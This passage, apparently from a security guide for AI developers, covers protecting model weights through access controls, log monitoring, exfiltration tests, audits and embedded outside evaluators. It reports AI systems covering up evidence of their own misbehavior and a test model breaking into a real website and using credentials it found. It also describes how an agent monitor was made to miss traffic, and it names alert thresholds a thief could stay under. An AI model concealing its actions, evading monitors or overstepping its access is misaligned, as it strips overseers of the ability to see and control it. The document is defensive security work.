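| Period | Work | Cost | Delay to researchers | Likely workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Remove unused rights, find stray copies, replace old keys, issue hardware keys | 4 engineer-months and $20,000 | Up to a day for anyone who loses a right they need | Private copies |
| Months 2–6 | Temporary access, recorded sessions, job identities, evaluation service | 30 engineer-months | Minutes per request | Shared sessions, permanent exceptions |
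| Months 7–12 | Two enclaves, key service, signed code, outbound limits | 36 engineer-months and network hardware | Hours per change to code in an enclave | Reviews nobody reads, work moved to unprotected machines |
| Later years | Separate room, chips with stronger protection | A deposit, then a large contract | None until the move | Managers postpone it |

The labor figures are guesses for planning. They add up to 70 engineer-months, or about six of the 24 security staff working full time on this for a year. The $20,000 covers two hardware keys for each of 200 people, at about $50 per key.

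The company doesn't need any new products for the first month's work. On the first day, it can remove access for the 146 people who haven't used it recently. Announcing this in advance would give people time to make private copies, so it is better to explain the change the same morning and have someone on hand who can restore access within an hour. Next, the company can search for stray copies. Replacing the three-year-old service keys will break some forgotten programs, so engineers should replace them one at a time, starting with the keys that can overwrite the final weights.

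From the second month, the company should build each replacement before it removes the old access route. The 15 people who run standard tests should lose direct access only in the week the evaluation service takes over their work. Once access requires a request, a researcher with an open session may let three colleagues use it, and the log will record their actions under the researcher's name. The best remedy is to make an individual request quicker than borrowing a session. Exceptions are harder to prevent, because a manager with a deadline will always have a good reason for one. Each exception should therefore have an owner and an expiry date, after which software removes it, and only the risk owner should be able to renew it.

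In January, the company should order the hardware that limits outgoing data, because delivery can take months and the hardware will be used from summer. The device should only measure traffic for its first month, since enforcing a guessed limit would interrupt legitimate work and lead engineers to raise the limit far too high. Requiring code to be signed causes the largest delay, and researchers will be tempted to debug elsewhere with a copy of the real model. A much smaller model outside the enclave gives them a legitimate place to debug, so only code for the full model has to wait.

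The slowest measures in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* take years to prepare, but in its first year the example company needs little more than its option on a separate room and a written list of features for its next hardware contract. Both are easy to put off because neither brings an immediate benefit. Tying them to the renewal date of the current data center contract gives managers a deadline they can't move.

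### What is known about the cost in speed

Few measurements exist of how access controls affect engineering speed. OpenAI isolated its research workloads this summer but gave no figure for the slowdown that followed. Nobody knows how long Poolside's five-week release would have taken under tighter rules.

Waiting time is easy to count but overstates the loss. If 12 researchers each submit five code changes a week and each change waits three hours for review, the waits add up to 180 hours a week, but the researchers do other work in the meantime. The company could learn more by introducing the new tools to 38 of its 76 researchers a month before the rest and comparing how many experiments each group completes. Even then, if researchers' output typically varies by half the average, a difference of less than about 22 percent between the groups could easily be chance.

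Organizations can limit the friction that controls cause by applying strict ones only to their most sensitive assets. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes sorting data and credentials into four categories. METR puts tight barriers around the two most sensitive and tries to limit friction for the others. An incident in March tested this arrangement. A researcher with no sensitive access was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine that held a METR key for public models. The researcher had built the agents' control page with AI help, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login. An intruder asked an agent for the key and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

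The barriers worked, in that the stolen key gave access only to public models. METR doesn't blame friction for the researcher's choice of machine, but the setup resembled a typical workaround. It was convenient, apparently well meant, and not covered by the controls on METR's own computers. METR has since tightened its rules on keeping credentials on outside devices and begun reviewing applications that researchers want to put online.

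### Reading the logs

METR took three weeks to notice the theft, for reasons that would apply at most AI companies. Its staff were used to experiments that use huge numbers of tokens, and to spurious error messages about usage limits. Its dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that had hit those limits. The credits were free, so no bill arrived, and METR couldn't cap spending on the key.

Theft of weights can go unnoticed in ordinary traffic in the same way, so the example company should compare the amount of data its storage sent with the amount expected from its job records. Each model server reads 1 terabyte when it starts, so if the cluster recorded 40 starts last week, storage should have sent about 40 terabytes to the model servers. If it sent 41, a log custodian needs to account for the extra terabyte.

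People rarely need to read the weight files, which makes alerts on their accounts simpler. The company could set one alert for any person who reads more than 1 gigabyte of weights in a day, and another for when all staff accounts together read more than 10 gigabytes in 90 days. The second catches someone who takes a little at a time. A thief who stayed just under that limit would need about two and a half years to collect 100 gigabytes, the smallest useful copy under RAND's assumption. Neither alert works in the environment where researchers run their own code, because every session there loads the whole model, so the company has to monitor the data leaving it instead.

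Someone also has to answer the alert. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes software that escalates any alert still unresolved after 12 hours. Whether that is soon enough for the example company depends on its outbound limits. At the training enclave's limit of 40 kilobytes a second, a thief could copy out 1.7 gigabytes in 12 hours, less than 0.2 percent of the model. Over an unrestricted 1-gigabit link, the thief could copy the whole model in 2.2 hours. Until the limits are in place, the company needs someone on call at night.

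Logs need protection from AI agents as well as from people. An October entry in METR's *Updates* warns that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehavior, and argues that companies should treat monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. At the example company, agents don't write their own log entries. The log custodians should also trigger a harmless event each week, such as a refused read, and check that it appears in the logs.

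### Attacking the company's own defenses

For an exfiltration test, the company puts a terabyte of random data in the training enclave and labels it as final weights, since using the real weights would risk their theft. A tester with an administrator's account tries to get the data out over the network, on a portable drive, and through the channel that returns evaluation results. At the limit of 40 kilobytes a second, no more than 144 megabytes should leave in an hour. If more does, the enclave has an exit that nobody listed.

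A penetration test is broader, because outside specialists look for any route to the weights. Companies often ask the testers to start from the internet, which mostly tests the external defenses. The example company should also give them an ordinary researcher's login, and in a second round an administrator's, since the design assumes that an attacker will eventually have one. If the testers fail, the result is encouraging but limited, because two testers working for two weeks put in only four person-weeks, while an OC3 group of ten people working for four months puts in about 170.

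The company also needs to practice revoking credentials. Otherwise, it will first learn which programs stop working without them during an emergency. After its March incident, METR revoked all the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the compromised machine, and copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. When it learned in May that hackers were targeting it, it shut down nearly all its public services and cut off internal access to sensitive data while it investigated.

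The first rehearsal can cover one model server. The custodians revoke its credential when traffic is low and time how long it takes for every system to reject it. They also have to shut the server down, because it still has the decrypted weights in memory and will keep serving customers. Later rehearsals can cover a signing key, whose loss would force the company to replace many certificates at once.

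### Five measures for a reviewer

| Measure | Formula | Value that should worry a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approved sessions | Privileged sessions that began with a valid grant ÷ all privileged sessions | 1,274 of 1,300 in a year (98%) |
| Reach of the final weights | Number of people and programs that can read them without a new approval, directly or by controlling another identity | 9, when the design allows 3 |
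| Removal delay | Time the last right ended − time employment ended | Median of 1 hour, longest 19 days |
| Stale exceptions | Exceptions renewed more than once ÷ all open exceptions | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Response ratio | Time from a test theft's start to a person's response ÷ time needed to remove a useful copy | 6 hours ÷ 7 hours (0.86) |

A rate of 98 percent still means 26 privileged sessions that nobody approved. The total has to come from the machines' own login records. If it came from the gateway that records approved sessions, any session that bypassed the gateway would be missing from both the total and the approved count, and the rate would be 100 percent.

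Counting who can reach the weights requires the same care, because the storage rules may list only the three approved services while six engineers can change what one of those services runs. The reviewer should look at the longest removal delay, since a thief needs only one forgotten account. A response ratio near 1 leaves almost no time to stop a theft after someone notices it. The company should aim for 0.1 or less by responding faster or lowering the outbound limit.

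Staff can improve most of these numbers without improving security. Approving every request raises the first, and closing an exception and opening an identical one a few days later lowers the fourth. A reviewer should therefore ask to see a few of the underlying cases each time.

### What a certificate or a SOC 2 report proves

An ISO 27001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit in each year between full audits. It shows that the company's management system meets the standard within the stated scope, not that the company can resist an attack. If the scope is "operation of the public model service", for example, the certificate doesn't cover the training cluster.

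American customers often ask for a SOC 2 report instead. An accounting firm examines the controls a company describes and gives an opinion on them. Every report covers security, and the company can add confidentiality, availability, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures. Type II is much more useful. A reader should still check whether the report covers the cloud provider's controls, since many don't.

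Auditors check samples, such as 25 of the example company's 1,300 privileged grants in a year. If 65 of the 1,300 lacked proper approval, a random sample of 25 would have about a 73 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one lacked approval, the chance would be about 2 percent. Sampling is a reasonable way to find careless habits, but it would probably miss an attacker who needed only one session.

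METR had completed a SOC 2 Type I examination before the March theft. The auditor didn't necessarily make a mistake, since a company is unlikely to include a researcher's personal cloud machine when it describes its own systems.

In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) tried to measure the difference between meeting a standard and having mature safeguards. They broke ISO 42001 into 159 audit items and applied them to an invented operator of self-driving vehicles. The operator conformed on 89.9 percent of the items, but only 34.3 percent of those reached the level they call high assurance. Other reasonable definitions of that level gave results from 22.4 to 46.2 percent. Because the operator was invented, the figures don't indicate how real companies would score, but they do show that an organization can pass most of an audit while running many of its practices weakly. Surve and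 colleagues add that their method doesn't estimate whether an attacker could break in, which requires technical testing.

Certification still has some value, because a company that can't give an auditor a list of the people who left last year and the dates their access ended probably can't remove access reliably either.

### Outsiders with an employee's access

Two leading developers have recently begun giving outsiders internal access to examine them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so independent evaluators should see the sensitive material and publish their conclusions. According to Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly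 the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block the researchers' reports, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and covers four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the methods used to align and control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers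 were disappointed and consider the program far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

These evaluators mainly study how models behave and whether the company would notice if they misbehaved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions, and model alignment. It supports extending the assessments to the protection of model weights, but doesn't focus on that. METR's presence at Anthropic therefore doesn't prove to a customer that someone has tested who can copy the weights.

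Where the subjects overlap, working inside a company reveals flaws that an auditor with a checklist would probably miss. In a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March, a METR employee found that changing a single setting made the monitoring system misidentify an agent's traffic, so the traffic went unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues quote METR's judgment that this was "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and found new vulnerabilities.

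The public sees only part of what the evaluators learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust its reading of evidence they can't see. Evaluators' access can also be too limited for the task. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they had six days on site, couldn't query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

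### Governing the evaluators' accounts

Outside evaluators who have the same access as employees are equally useful targets for thieves. The hackers who targeted the evaluator METR in May may have wanted access to the most advanced models. They tried stolen passwords, probed newly launched services and attempted to phish staff. During the same period, METR had accidentally left a database vulnerable in a way that could have exposed some sensitive model outputs. An outside researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered it.

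Evaluators' test environments can also cause security incidents. OpenAI describes a hacking exercise run by the security company Irregular, in which a configuration mistake connected the models to the public internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. One model broke into the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it.

Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site testing can be safer than remote testing, because the developer doesn't have to send model credentials over the internet. They recommend company-managed devices, least privilege, activity logs and a way to cut off access quickly. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Bank supervisors already work under similar rules. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room with read-only access to the bank's systems, and some senior American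 examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

These measures could also undermine the evaluators' independence. Managers could use the activity log to see what evaluators are investigating, or suspend their accounts to stop an awkward inquiry. At the example company, the log custodians should therefore hold the evaluators' records and keep those records from the teams under review. Any custodian should be able to suspend an evaluator's account immediately if it appears compromised, but should have to give the evaluator and the board a written reason the same day.

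A company of 200 people can't host six outsiders all year, and few organizations are qualified to do this work. The company could host one evaluator for three weeks, the length of METR's pilot. The evaluator would get a company laptop, read access to agent logs and access rules, and an account that expires on the last day. They could attack the weight enclave using the dummy file but would have no right to request the real weights.
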